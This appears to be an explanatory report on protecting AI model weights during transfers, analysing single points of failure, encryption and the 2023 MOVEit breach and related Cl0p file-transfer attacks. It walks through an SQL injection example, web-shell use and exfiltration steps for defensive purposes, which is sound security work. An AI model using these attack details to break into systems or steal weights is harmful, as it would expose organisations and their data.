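# Securing transfers of AI model weights against single-point failures

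## How model weights are moved and what a single point of failure is

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, store the weights in very large files and copy these files between data centres, cloud providers, testers and customers. A secure transfer delivers a complete, unaltered copy to the intended recipient and lets nobody else obtain one. Each transfer relies on upload programs, accounts, gateways, storage services and key servers, many of which also serve other users. A single point of failure is any component whose compromise alone is enough to expose, alter or block the transferred weights.

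### Why one complete copy is enough

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word fragment. The code that does the multiplying is fairly short, and nearly everything that training adds is in the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes weights as billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over a network, so they can watch for misuse and cut off customers.

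Someone who has copied a model's weights needs little else to use it. The American research organisation RAND (2024), whose study of weight security supplied much of the field's vocabulary, identified only two other requirements. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The other is the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, which a thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The thief avoids the main expense, which is training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

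Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that whoever holds the weights can also strip out the safety training. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that a developer cannot recall weights it has published or monitor what people do with them. The same is true of stolen weights.

### Size and transfer time

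The size of a weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes (TB).

Network speeds are measured in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a 2-terabyte transfer carries 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. That takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, and 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. Real transfers take longer because disks, protocol overhead and other traffic slow them down.

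RAND considers the large size of frontier models an advantage for defenders, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice or stop than a short document. If a company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, a two-terabyte file would take about eighteen and a half days to get out. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied attackers who compress weights before sneaking them out of a data centre. Shrinking the file tenfold would cut the time to less than two days. Size helps even less during an authorised transfer, because the people watching the network expect to see several terabytes leave.

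### The main routes

Developers most routinely move model weights from the site where they train a model to the cloud that serves it to users. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each developer has one deployment account in every AWS Region (a geographic cluster of data centres) where Bedrock is available. Once the developer has delivered a model, AWS makes a deep copy of the developer's inference and training software in those accounts. An AWS team runs the accounts, and the developer has no access to them. This keeps customers' prompts away from the developer, but the developer's direct control ends at delivery, and the number of accounts to defend grows with the number of Regions.

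Laboratories move weights from one cloud to another when they rent computing power from more than one company. Each provider has its own accounts, keys and logs, so neither can see the file's whole path.

AI laboratories also hand models to outside evaluators and to governments. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Keating (2026), in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the model o3 (quoted by van der Weij in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August Venado was running o3 on a classified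 network. Carrying the weights by hand removes every online gateway from the path, but the courier, the drives and the machine that reads them could still be points of failure.

Delivery to a customer's premises is similar, but the customer may have far weaker security than a weapons laboratory. RAND lists this arrangement, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently, among the five environments where weights need protection.

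Finally, a developer can publish a model through a hub such as Hugging Face, a shared online service for storing and distributing model files. Published weights are no longer secret, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of them. People who download the files still have reason to check that they match what the developer uploaded. Hubs also hold private files, and keeping those secret matters as much as it does on any other route.

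### Three kinds of failure

Security engineers classify failures by what the victim loses. In a confidentiality failure, someone unauthorised can read the weights. In an integrity failure, the recipient gets weights that differ from the ones sent, either by accident or because someone tampered with them. An attacker may have chosen the changes so that the model misbehaves only on certain inputs. In an availability failure, the weights do not arrive, or nobody can open them. Confidentiality cannot be restored once it is lost, but an availability failure usually only causes a delay if the sender still has the original weights.

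A component can be a single point of failure for availability but not for confidentiality. For example, losing the only cable into a building cuts off network transfers, but a properly encrypted file can cross that cable safely. Measures against one kind of failure can also worsen another. A spare copy in a second storage service protects against an outage but gives a thief another place to try to steal the weights. RAND warns that weights in an otherwise well-defended system can still be stolen if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

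An analyst can find the single points of failure in a transfer by taking each component in turn and working out what an attacker could do with full control of that component and nothing else. In an invented example, six components each have a 2% chance of compromise in a year, independently of one another, and compromising any one of them exposes the weights. The chance of exposure is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. If an attacker must instead defeat two independent safeguards, each with the same 2% chance of compromise, the chance of exposure drops to 0.02², or 0.04%. This second result depends heavily on the safeguards being independent. Two layers of encryption that use the same faulty software library can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

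### The cryptography involved

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble a file and to restore it. It is fast enough for terabytes of data, and a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long but has far too many possible values to guess. But the sender and recipient both need the key, and if it is sent unprotected with the file, anyone who intercepts both can decrypt the file.

Public-key cryptography solves this with a linked pair of keys. The recipient publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key decrypts it. These operations are too slow for large files, so senders combine the two methods:

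1. The sender generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The sender encrypts the data key with a wrapping key, which may be the recipient's public key or a key inside a key management service (KMS), a service that holds wrapping keys and decides who may use them.
3. The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key travel to the recipient, together or separately.
4. The recipient unwraps the data key and decrypts the weights.

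Once the weights are encrypted, the secret to protect is a 32-byte key instead of a two-terabyte file. The key's small size makes it much easier to guard but also much easier to steal. A traffic cap that would delay the theft of the file for weeks would not stop the key from leaking to someone who already has the encrypted copy.

The security of encrypted weights depends on who can unwrap the data key. A Bedrock customer can choose their own key to protect a customised model. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains that Bedrock then creates a grant, a standing permission to use that key, which lets it send KMS requests to generate and decrypt data keys. The customer owns the key, but Bedrock can decrypt the model while the grant is in place. This is encryption at rest, which protects stored files, though the system that stores them can often decrypt them too. With end-to-end encryption,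 the sender encrypts the files and only the intended recipient can decrypt them.

Engineers use hashes and signatures to show the recipient who made a file, which encryption alone does not do. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash posted beside it, so the sender signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. Since a large model usually spans many files, the sender can sign one list of all their hashes, called a signed manifest. A valid signature shows that the files match what the key's holder signed, but not that the weights were sound to begin with or that nobody had stolen the signing key.

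Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, applies these tools to a live connection. The server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties its public key to its name. The two machines then agree on temporary symmetric keys and use them to encrypt everything they exchange. An eavesdropper sees only encrypted data, and the receiving machine detects any tampering along the way. TLS protects the data only while it travels between the two ends of the connection.

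### One transfer, component by component

A laboratory might send a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from its training site to a serving cloud through a commercial file-transfer gateway. Client software at the training site reads the file, opens a TLS connection to the gateway and presents credentials, such as a password or an access token. The gateway decrypts the incoming stream, checks the account's permissions and writes the file to temporary storage, which encrypts it at rest with keys from a key service. When the destination later connects, the gateway has the file decrypted and sends it over a new TLS connection.

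Every connection in this chain is encrypted, but the gateway still holds readable weights twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. TLS cannot prevent this because the gateway is an endpoint of each connection. The table applies the test above first to this transfer, then to a version in which the client also encrypts the file to the destination's public key and signs a manifest.

| Component under the attacker's control | TLS on every hop | End-to-end encryption and signed manifest added |
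|---|---|---|
| Client software | Read, alter or block | Read, alter or block |
| Sender's credentials | Read or replace the waiting file, if the account permits it | Delete the file, or replace it with one that fails the signature check |
| Gateway | Read, alter or block | Block |
| Temporary storage | Read, if it can also obtain decryption; alter or block | Block |
| Key service | Unwrap data keys, which helps only with a copy of the encrypted file; block by deleting keys | Block, if temporary storage still depends on it |
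| Destination | Read, alter or block | Read, alter or block |

End-to-end encryption therefore prevents a single breach between the sender and the recipient from exposing the model. It does not protect the weights at either end, where they are readable. In practice, the client would encrypt the file in chunks so that an interrupted transfer can resume.

The gateway needs particular attention because it faces the internet and handles many organisations' files. In 2023 criminals used a flaw in one such product, MOVEit, to steal data from many of its users. A company's engineers may also overlook some intermediaries. Many organisations run devices that decrypt incoming traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again, and each of these is another machine that can read the file. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) drew attention to the risks of this practice in *NSA Releases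 Cyber Advisory* (2019). TLS software also has flaws. RAND counted 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in nine years in OpenSSL, a leading implementation.

A transfer can therefore follow the usual wording of security guidance and still expose the weights. For example, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists the control "Encrypt model weights at rest and in transit". The transfer above meets it by encrypting the weights over the network and on disk, but the whole model is still readable in the gateway's memory.

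### Attackers and security levels

How much of this a laboratory must fix depends on which attackers it expects. RAND's 2024 study sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should withstand.

| Class and level | Operations in the class |
|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attempts |
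| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks |
| OC3, SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| OC4, SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5, SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND built the scheme from interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 attack methods, each scored for how feasible it is for each class of attacker. It generally introduces a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. Encryption in transit is introduced at SL2. From SL3 upward, RAND also calls for independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, which directly addresses single points of failure.

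The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed widely about the upper ones. Some held that SL3 would stop everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much lower. This is one person's estimate and is now eighteen months old.

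### The public record of theft in transit

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of someone stealing a frontier model's weights by breaking into the infrastructure transferring them. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access, so both leaks look like failures at the receiving end rather than in the transfer itself.

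A more recent Reuters story, Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, likewise describes few known thefts of weights, in contrast to the many reported cases of Chinese companies training their own systems on American models' outputs. It covers letters in which Representative Ro Khanna asked five American companies for data on all known attempts by hostile actors to access their weights. Senators had asked laboratories in the spring whether they believed they could robustly secure their weights, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, quotes one witness, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, who thought that the United States could not safeguard its weights if China decided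 to steal them, though he was judging the defences and named no theft.

How much the lack of reported thefts should reassure us depends on the chance, *d*, that a theft would have become public by now. Leaving aside false reports, hearing nothing multiplies the odds that a theft has happened by 1 − *d*. If someone initially thinks a theft is 20% likely, hearing nothing should lower that to about 2% if nine in ten thefts would have become public, but only to about 18% if one in ten would have. The second case seems closer to the truth for capable states, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. No one publishes how many weight transfers take place either, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the public record.

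A lack of reported thefts is stronger evidence about extortionists than about other thieves, because extortionists have to tell their victims and often tell the public too. Their attacks on file-transfer software are well documented, though they mostly took personal and business data.

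## The MOVEit breach of 2023

In late May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used a flaw in MOVEit Transfer to steal files from organisations around the world, then demanded money to keep them private. MOVEit Transfer, made by the American company Progress Software, is managed file transfer (MFT) software, which runs on a server and lets organisations exchange files under central control and logging. The attackers could take any file on the server, and a laboratory could send a checkpoint through the same kind of system.

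### What MOVEit did for its customers

A sender uploaded a file to the MOVEit server, which stored it until the recipient collected it. Progress let users reach the server from a web browser, a desktop program, an add-in for Microsoft Outlook or their own software. One customer was the government of Nova Scotia, and the province's privacy commissioner later investigated its use of the product. *MOVEit File Transfer System Privacy Breach* (Ralph, 2025) explains that staff logged in to send individual files, while other systems moved files automatically on a schedule.

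Senders and recipients often worked for different organisations, so many customers opened the server's web pages to the whole internet. The security company Rapid7 (2023) reported that roughly 2,500 MOVEit Transfer servers were exposed in this way on 31 May 2023. Anyone who found a flaw they could exploit without a password could try it on all of them.

The attackers did not have to break MOVEit's encryption. According to Progress' *Privacy, Security Standards, and Auditing Requirements*, MOVEit encrypted every connection, and it encrypted every file on disk with 256-bit AES, the standard symmetric cipher, using a module that the US and Canadian governments had certified.

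### The attack, step by step

MOVEit kept its accounts, login sessions and file listings in a database, which it queried in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data. A badly written program might look up a user with the query

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '[input]'`

and paste in whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every user, and the database returns all of them. The database has no way of knowing that part of the query came from a stranger.

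MOVEit had a flaw of this type, which now has the catalogue number CVE-2023-34362. It was a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists. FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023) dates the first attacks to 27 May, during a holiday weekend in the United States. They generally went as follows:

1. The attackers sent automated requests that used the SQL flaw to get into the server without a password.
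2. They planted a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets an attacker run commands through it. This one, LEMURLOOT, had the file name human2.aspx, in imitation of MOVEit's own human.aspx, and obeyed only requests that carried a 36-character password.
3. LEMURLOOT sent back an inventory. Mandiant's *MOVEit Transfer* (2023), a guide from the Google-owned security firm, lists the path, uploader and size of every file among the data it took. If the customer kept its files in Microsoft's Azure cloud, LEMURLOOT also took the keys to that storage account.
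4. The attackers downloaded the files in bulk.

Kroll's *MOVEit Vulnerability Investigations Uncover Additional Exfiltration Method* (2023), which draws on the firm's own investigations of the breach, describes two ways the attackers got readable files. In the vast majority of Kroll's cases, LEMURLOOT added a login session for an existing top-level administrator to the database, or created a new administrator account if it found none. The attackers then used MOVEit's ordinary download function, and MOVEit decrypted the files. In about 5% of cases, LEMURLOOT fetched the files itself. It called MOVEit's GetBaseKeyProvider function to retrieve the encryption keys, then called another MOVEit function that used those keys to decrypt the files.

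Kroll reconstructed two of these rarer cases in detail. The attackers started stealing data about 14 minutes after breaking in in one case and 10 minutes after in the other, then sent several thousand automated requests over the next few hours. A two-terabyte model would have taken longer to copy than most of what they stole, but even a connection of 100 megabits per second can carry two terabytes in about 44 hours, and Progress didn't publish a patch until 31 May, four days after the first attacks.

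Progress discovered the flaw late on 28 May, its chief information officer told TechCentral. A senior CISA official quoted in Insurance Journal (2023) said that many organisations installed the patch before anyone attacked them. The Government of Nova Scotia's *The Cyber Security Attack on Nova Scotia’s MOVEit System* (2024) reports that the province installed the patch on 1 June, but attackers had already taken 5,860 files on 30 and 31 May. The province's investigators found that the theft did not extend beyond MOVEit. The attackers did not need to breach other systems, because they could take the files from the gateway itself.

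Patching did not remove attackers who were already inside. Kroll's *Responding to the Critical MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362)* (2023) noted that the sessions LEMURLOOT injected never expired and seemed to survive a server restart. The FBI and CISA warned that the false administrator accounts would also remain if a victim rebuilt the web server but kept the old database. Stolen Azure keys would keep working until the customer replaced them. By 5 July, Progress had also disclosed five more flaws in the product, which needed further patches.

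### How many were affected

The security company Emsisoft counted victims from breach notices, company filings and Cl0p's website. The final tally in *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* (28 June 2024) is 2,773 organisations and 95,788,491 people. Some people are counted more than once because several organisations lost their data, and Emsisoft could not correct for this. Organisations that never disclosed a loss are missing from both totals unless Cl0p named them.

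Cybersecurity Dive calculated from data up to the start of 2024 that 84% of the known victims were affected through another company rather than through a server of their own. Emsisoft describes chains in which an organisation used a vendor, which used a contractor, which used a subcontractor, which used MOVEit. An AI laboratory's weights could be exposed in the same way if it sent them to an outside evaluator through the evaluator's own gateway, and the laboratory might never have heard of the product that the gateway used.

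### Nearly two years of probing

Cl0p seems to have known about the flaw long before using it on a large scale. *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) reports that Kroll's investigators found similar activity in customers' web server logs from 6 to 18 July 2021, at a pace that suggested manual work. The activity returned for about two hours on 27 April 2022, when it looked automated. It appeared again on 15 and 16 May 2023, on a much larger scale, and on 22 May, five days before the mass attack.

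Each time, the visitor retrieved the ID number of the organisation that ran the server, which would have told Cl0p whose files it could reach. Retrieving an ID is much less than stealing files, so the logs alone do not prove that Cl0p had a finished exploit in 2021. Kroll nevertheless concluded with high confidence that Cl0p was using or testing the exploit by July of that year. If so, even fully updated MOVEit servers were open to Cl0p for nearly 23 months. A laboratory that sends weights through a fully patched gateway may therefore still be exposed to unpublished flaws.

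### Why encryption at rest did not help

A trust boundary encloses all the components that an attacker can reach after compromising one of them. *Cl0p Til you Drop*, an analysis of the Cl0p group's campaigns first published by the security company Team Cymru in August 2026, attributes the theft to where this boundary lay. In MOVEit, the web application, the stored files and the ability to decrypt them were all inside the same boundary. The application had to decrypt files to deliver them to users, so anyone who took over the application could decrypt them too.

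Team Cymru illustrates this with the call to GetBaseKeyProvider, which Kroll saw in only about one case in twenty. The more common method supports the argument better, because most of the attackers never handled a key. MOVEit decrypted the files for anyone it accepted as an administrator, so a longer key or a stronger cipher would not have helped.

Encryption at rest protects files from someone who steals a disk or breaks into the storage system without breaking into the application. IBM's *Server-Side Encryption-at-Rest (EAR)*, the documentation for a competing transfer product, recommends the feature for this purpose and explains that the server decrypts files automatically when a user downloads them. MOVEit's weakness therefore came from a common design choice as well as a programming error. Moving the keys to a separate service would not have been enough if the web application could still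 use that service to decrypt any file.

Running the software in-house did not help either. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario investigated a health-data organisation that ran MOVEit on its own internal server and relied on it to encrypt the files it exchanged. The attackers still got in, because the organisation had the same application with the same privileges.

### If the sender had encrypted the files

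The SQL injection, the web shell and the bulk download would still have worked if the senders had used end-to-end encryption, but the attackers could not have read the files.

This holds only if the server has no control over the encryption. If the sender gets the recipient's public key from the gateway, an attacker who controls the gateway can substitute their own key and read everything the sender uploads from then on. If a web page from the gateway does the encrypting, the attacker can change the page so that it also sends them the data key. The laboratory therefore needs to get its encryption software from another source and check the recipient's public key through another channel.

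A server full of unreadable files would still give a good deal away:

- **Names.** LEMURLOOT's inventory included file paths, uploaders, folder owners and the organisations on the server. A path can reveal that a model exists and who is testing it. The names of the people involved are useful for a follow-up attack on the sender or recipient, whose machines do hold readable weights.
- **Sizes.** Encryption barely changes the size of a file, so an attacker could still estimate how many parameters the model has.
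- **Timing.** A burst of uploads to an evaluator may show that a release is near.

Random file names and neutral account names would hide most of the first item. The sender can obscure the sizes by padding the upload, for example to the next whole terabyte, though this makes the transfer longer. Hiding the timing is harder because it would require dummy transfers of a similar size.

The attackers could also do damage without reading anything. Kroll noted that the SQL flaw might let an attacker change or delete parts of the database. An attacker posing as an administrator could presumably delete the files too, though this would mainly delay the sender.

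Substitution is more serious. An attacker could delete the real checkpoint and upload a doctored one under the same name. The recipient would catch this by checking a signed manifest. But the attacker could instead upload an older checkpoint, perhaps from before the laboratory fixed a safety problem, along with its genuine manifest. To prevent this, the manifest should also state the version and the intended recipient, and the recipient should know which version to expect.

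Finally, the attackers would keep their copy of the encrypted file, so they could read the weights if the recipient's private key leaked a year later.

### Allowing only known web paths

Team Cymru's main recommendation is to put a web application firewall in front of the server to reject every request except those for a short list of permitted pages. It estimates that a typical file-transfer product has about 15 legitimate web paths, and that outsiders need only some of them. In its view, such a list would have blocked both the SQL injection and the web shell.

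The claim about the web shell is convincing. No legitimate user had ever requested human2.aspx, so no sensible list would have included it, and the attackers could not have sent LEMURLOOT commands over the web. Both methods that Kroll found depended on those commands, so a strict list would very probably have stopped the campaign in the form it took.

The claim about the injection is weaker. The exploit worked through two components, moveitisapi.dll and guestaccess.aspx, which Kroll describes as legitimate parts of MOVEit. Team Cymru's sample list blocks both, but it was written after the attack's method was known. An administrator writing a list in early 2023 would have had to leave them open if partners relied on them. An attacker who expected a filter might then have used the injection to write a login session into the database, without needing a web shell. Or they could have hidden the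 shell under a permitted path, as Team Cymru reports happened in a Cl0p campaign against a different product in 2026.

A list of permitted *addresses* is stronger, and of the measures discussed here it is the most likely to have stopped the attack outright. Mandiant advised customers to accept connections only from known addresses where possible, but acknowledged that this may not be feasible for an organisation with many scattered customers. It is much easier for weight transfers, since the sender may have only a handful of recipients, each with a few fixed machines. If a MOVEit server had refused all web traffic from unknown addresses, Cl0p's first request would have failed, whatever flaw it was meant to exploit. The group would have had to break into a partner's network first.

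Some customers may have been safe without either kind of list. Akamai, which sells a web application firewall, reported that it had protected customers from attempts to exploit the flaw. This is Akamai's own account, and it does not show how well the firewall would work against the next unknown flaw.

### Keeping logs and deleting files

Team Cymru also recommends keeping access logs for at least 12 months and preferably 24. The dates of the probing support the longer period. On 27 May 2023, a 12-month log would have reached back only to late May 2022, after the visits of July 2021 and April 2022. A 24-month log would have included both.

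But someone would have needed a reason to look. Team Cymru argues that defenders could have found the April 2022 visits by searching for the internet addresses published after Cl0p's attack on GoAnywhere, another transfer product, in early 2023. Judging by Kroll's list of addresses, an exact search would have found nothing, because the April 2022 address was close to four linked to the GoAnywhere attack but was not one of them. A search of the whole block of neighbouring addresses would have found the visits. The July 2021 visits were easier to spot because they came from an address already linked to Cl0p's attempts on a third product that same month.

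Logs could not have stopped the attack by themselves, though an early discovery might have led a customer to restrict access or alert Progress. They were more useful afterwards, for working out what the attackers had taken. MOVEit's own transfer log did not record files that LEMURLOOT fetched itself unless the customer had switched on extra logging, so Kroll had to compare web server and firewall records. An AI laboratory in this position would badly want to know whether the attackers had taken a whole model or only part of one.

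Deleting files soon after delivery would have reduced the loss, in some cases substantially. MOVEit kept files for 14 days by default, but Ralph found that some users in Nova Scotia kept them considerably longer, and that the government had no rule against it. She concluded that this had significantly worsened the breach. Mandiant recommended automatic deletion and noted that MOVEit's archives of old packages were stored on the server as unencrypted ZIP files, which an administrator would have to delete separately.

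Early deletion would have reduced the number of records Nova Scotia lost. A laboratory that loses one current checkpoint has lost the model, so for weights the benefit of early deletion is a lower chance that a checkpoint is on the gateway during a breach. Suppose a laboratory sends one checkpoint every 30 days, and attackers control the gateway for four days at a random time. If each file stays for 14 days, the chance of an overlap is (14 + 4)/30, or 60%. If the laboratory deletes each file after six hours, the chance falls to 4.25/30, or about 14%. These figures count any overlap as a theft, although six hours might not be long enough to copy the whole file.

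The calculation also assumes that the attackers leave after four days. If their login session never expires, they could wait for the next upload, and deleting files early would help little. The sender's encryption would still protect the contents of that upload.

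## Other file-transfer breaches, 2020 to 2026

Cl0p attacked file-transfer software both before and after MOVEit. Team Cymru counts ten campaigns by the group between December 2020 and August 2026, eight of which used zero-days. Six of the targets were products for moving or sharing files: Accellion FTA, SolarWinds Serv-U, GoAnywhere, MOVEit, Cleo and Gladinet CentreStack. The other four were PaperCut (print management), SysAid (IT support), Oracle E-Business Suite (business operations) and PTC Windchill (product design storage). All ten handled valuable files and had web pages open to the internet.

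The figure of eight in ten covers only Cl0p's known campaigns, and the share among all attacks may be very different. Small attacks through old flaws attract little attention and may never be listed. Still, this one criminal group has repeatedly found or bought unknown flaws in this kind of software, so a laboratory should expect more such flaws.

Team Cymru has weaker evidence for its advice to treat October to December as a period of high risk. Five of the ten campaigns began in that quarter, but if ten campaigns started at random times of year, at least five would fall in the same quarter about 31% of the time. The link with holidays is more plausible, because fewer defenders are at work then. The attackers hit MOVEit over a holiday weekend and CentreStack on Thanksgiving Day. A laboratory can easily act on this by not leaving weights on a shared server over a long weekend.

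### Six attacks compared

The table covers five of Cl0p's campaigns and a 2025 attack on GoAnywhere by other criminals. Several of the flaws involved deserialisation, in which a program turns received data back into working objects. An attacker who controls that data can often make the program run commands.

| Product and date | Flaw | State of patching | What the attackers took | How victims learned |
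|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion FTA, December 2020 to January 2021 | SQL injection and others | No patch at first | Stored files | Vendor alerts and extortion emails |
| GoAnywhere, January 2023 | Deserialisation of licence data | No patch at first | Stored files | Vendor alerts and extortion demands |
| Cleo, late 2024 | Unrestricted file upload | Patch available but inadequate | Business files | A security company's warning, then extortion |
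| GoAnywhere, September 2025 | Deserialisation of signed licence data | No patch at first | Files from at least one victim | Vendor alerts; ransomware in at least one case |
| CentreStack, November 2025 | Access to a settings file | No patch for two days | Undisclosed | A public warning three weeks later |
| Windchill, June to July 2026 | Deserialisation | Probably no patch at first | Engineering and design data | Extortion emails |

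Many victims found out only because the thieves demanded money. Team Cymru notes that in the 2025 Oracle campaign, investigators dated the confirmed break-ins to August, but the extortion emails came on 29 September.

### A late patch and an inadequate one

Accellion's File Transfer Appliance (FTA) was near the end of its life when the attacks began, and the company was already moving customers to a newer product, Kiteworks. Accellion fixed the first flaws within days, but the attackers returned in January 2021 and exploited others. A review by the accountancy firm KPMG found that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand missed the first fix because Accellion's email about it never arrived. Otto (2026) reports in *Kiteworks lifts shutdown advisory after 'credible threat intelligence' from federal authorities* that hundreds of organisations were breached. A laboratory that replaces an old transfer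 route should therefore switch the old one off, even if one partner wants to keep using it.

Cleo makes three file-transfer products, Harmony, VLTrader and LexiCom. In October 2024 it patched a flaw that let outsiders upload files to a server. In December the security company Huntress found attackers breaking into patched servers by placing files in a folder whose contents the Cleo software ran automatically. Cleo issued another update two days after Huntress's warning.

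Analysts disagreed about whether the attackers had bypassed the October patch or found a separate flaw in the same part of the program. Either way, servers running the latest version were still vulnerable, so checking version numbers would have missed the problem. A laboratory could ask a tester to attack an updated gateway before sending weights through it again, though the tester might also miss the flaw. Switching off the automatic folder would have removed one easy way for attackers to run commands, whichever flaw let the file in.

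### Keys that every server trusts

Both attacks on GoAnywhere used the code that handles licence information from its maker, Fortra. In 2025, GoAnywhere processed this information only if it carried a valid Fortra signature. The attackers still got malicious data through, and researchers at the security companies watchTowr and Rapid7 asked how the attackers had obtained valid signatures. They might have stolen Fortra's private key, or tricked its licensing system into signing something harmful. Fortra's account of its investigation, published that October, did not settle the question.

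If someone had stolen the key, every GoAnywhere server that trusted it would have been at risk, even if its administrators had made no mistakes. Customers could not have fixed this by changing their passwords. Signed manifests for weights carry the same risk. The recipient's software should accept only the laboratory's signing key, since anyone holding another key it trusts could pass off altered weights as genuine.

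CentreStack had a related weakness. *Hardcoded Keys Are Back*, a post about an earlier flaw in the product, attributes that flaw to secret keys that Gladinet built into the software. Such keys are the same in every copy, so someone who extracts one from one installation can use it against the others.

In November 2025 the attackers tried to steal web.config, a settings file that can contain the server's secret keys. Team Cymru reports that their first attempts failed. Huntress linked those attempts to the earlier flaw. The attackers then succeeded with a new exploit, and Gladinet released an emergency patch two days later. In January the internet address behind the attack briefly hosted a CentreStack login page, probably for the attackers to practise on. Blocking a published exploit gives little protection against attackers who can develop another one during the attack.

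### Windchill: theft of designs

Engineers use Windchill, made by the American company PTC, to store product drawings, models and specifications. FlexPLM is a related product for retailers and clothing companies. Design files resemble model weights more closely than the personal records stolen through MOVEit do, because a competitor can use a stolen design and the owner cannot make it secret again by changing a password.

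The Hacker News' *Cl0p Affiliates Target Internet-Exposed PTC Windchill and FlexPLM with Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that the intruders used one flaw to get information from FlexPLM without logging in, then another in Windchill's login code to run commands. They planted web shells in the login folder, listed the server's files, and gathered engineering and design data to steal. As with MOVEit, the data and the web pages were on the same system.

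PTC released a patch on 17 June 2026. The next day it published signs of an attack for customers to look for, according to SecurityWeek's *PTC Windchill Vulnerability Exploited in Ransomware Campaign*. LeMagIT's *Cl0p revient avec une nouvelle campagne d'exploitation de vulnérabilité* dates the first extortion emails to 20 July, 33 days after the patch. Team Cymru thinks the attacks began in early June, which would make the flaw a zero-day. However, Hive Pro's *Cl0p-Linked Actors Exploit PTC Windchill and FlexPLM in Data Theft Campaign* points out that only one source supports the early date and that no published trace is older than 18 June. It also warns that extortion emails in Cl0p's name do not prove who broke in.

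By mid-August, Cl0p's website listed more than 40 organisations, including Shell, Philips and the payments company Fiserv (Kovacs, 2026, *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign*). Listing a company does not prove that Cl0p has its files. Philips confirmed a breach of one internal server, while Shell and General Electric said they were investigating (IT Masters Mag, *Ransomware Clop ataca a GE, Philips y Shell vía PTC Windchill*). Cl0p claimed to have 89 gigabytes of Shell's data, including technical drawings.

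Cl0p claims to have taken 89 gigabytes from one victim. That is less than a twentieth of the size of a two-terabyte model, but it is enough to hold a model of about 44 billion parameters at two bytes each, or a larger model that an attacker has compressed to fit.

The campaign also shows a limit of Team Cymru's proposed list of permitted web paths. Such a list has to include Windchill's login page, but the attackers exploited a flaw in the login code and put their web shells beside it. Team Cymru acknowledges this but thinks that restricting the FlexPLM page to known partners would probably have stopped the attack.

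### ShareFile: a shutdown before a patch

On 10 July 2026 Progress, the maker of MOVEit, told some customers of another of its products, ShareFile, to switch off their Storage Zone Controllers because of a "credible external security threat". These servers let customers keep files on their own storage while Progress's cloud service handles logins and sharing. Progress also disabled these customers' accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Progress Tells ShareFile Customers to Shut Down Storage Zone Controllers* (2026).

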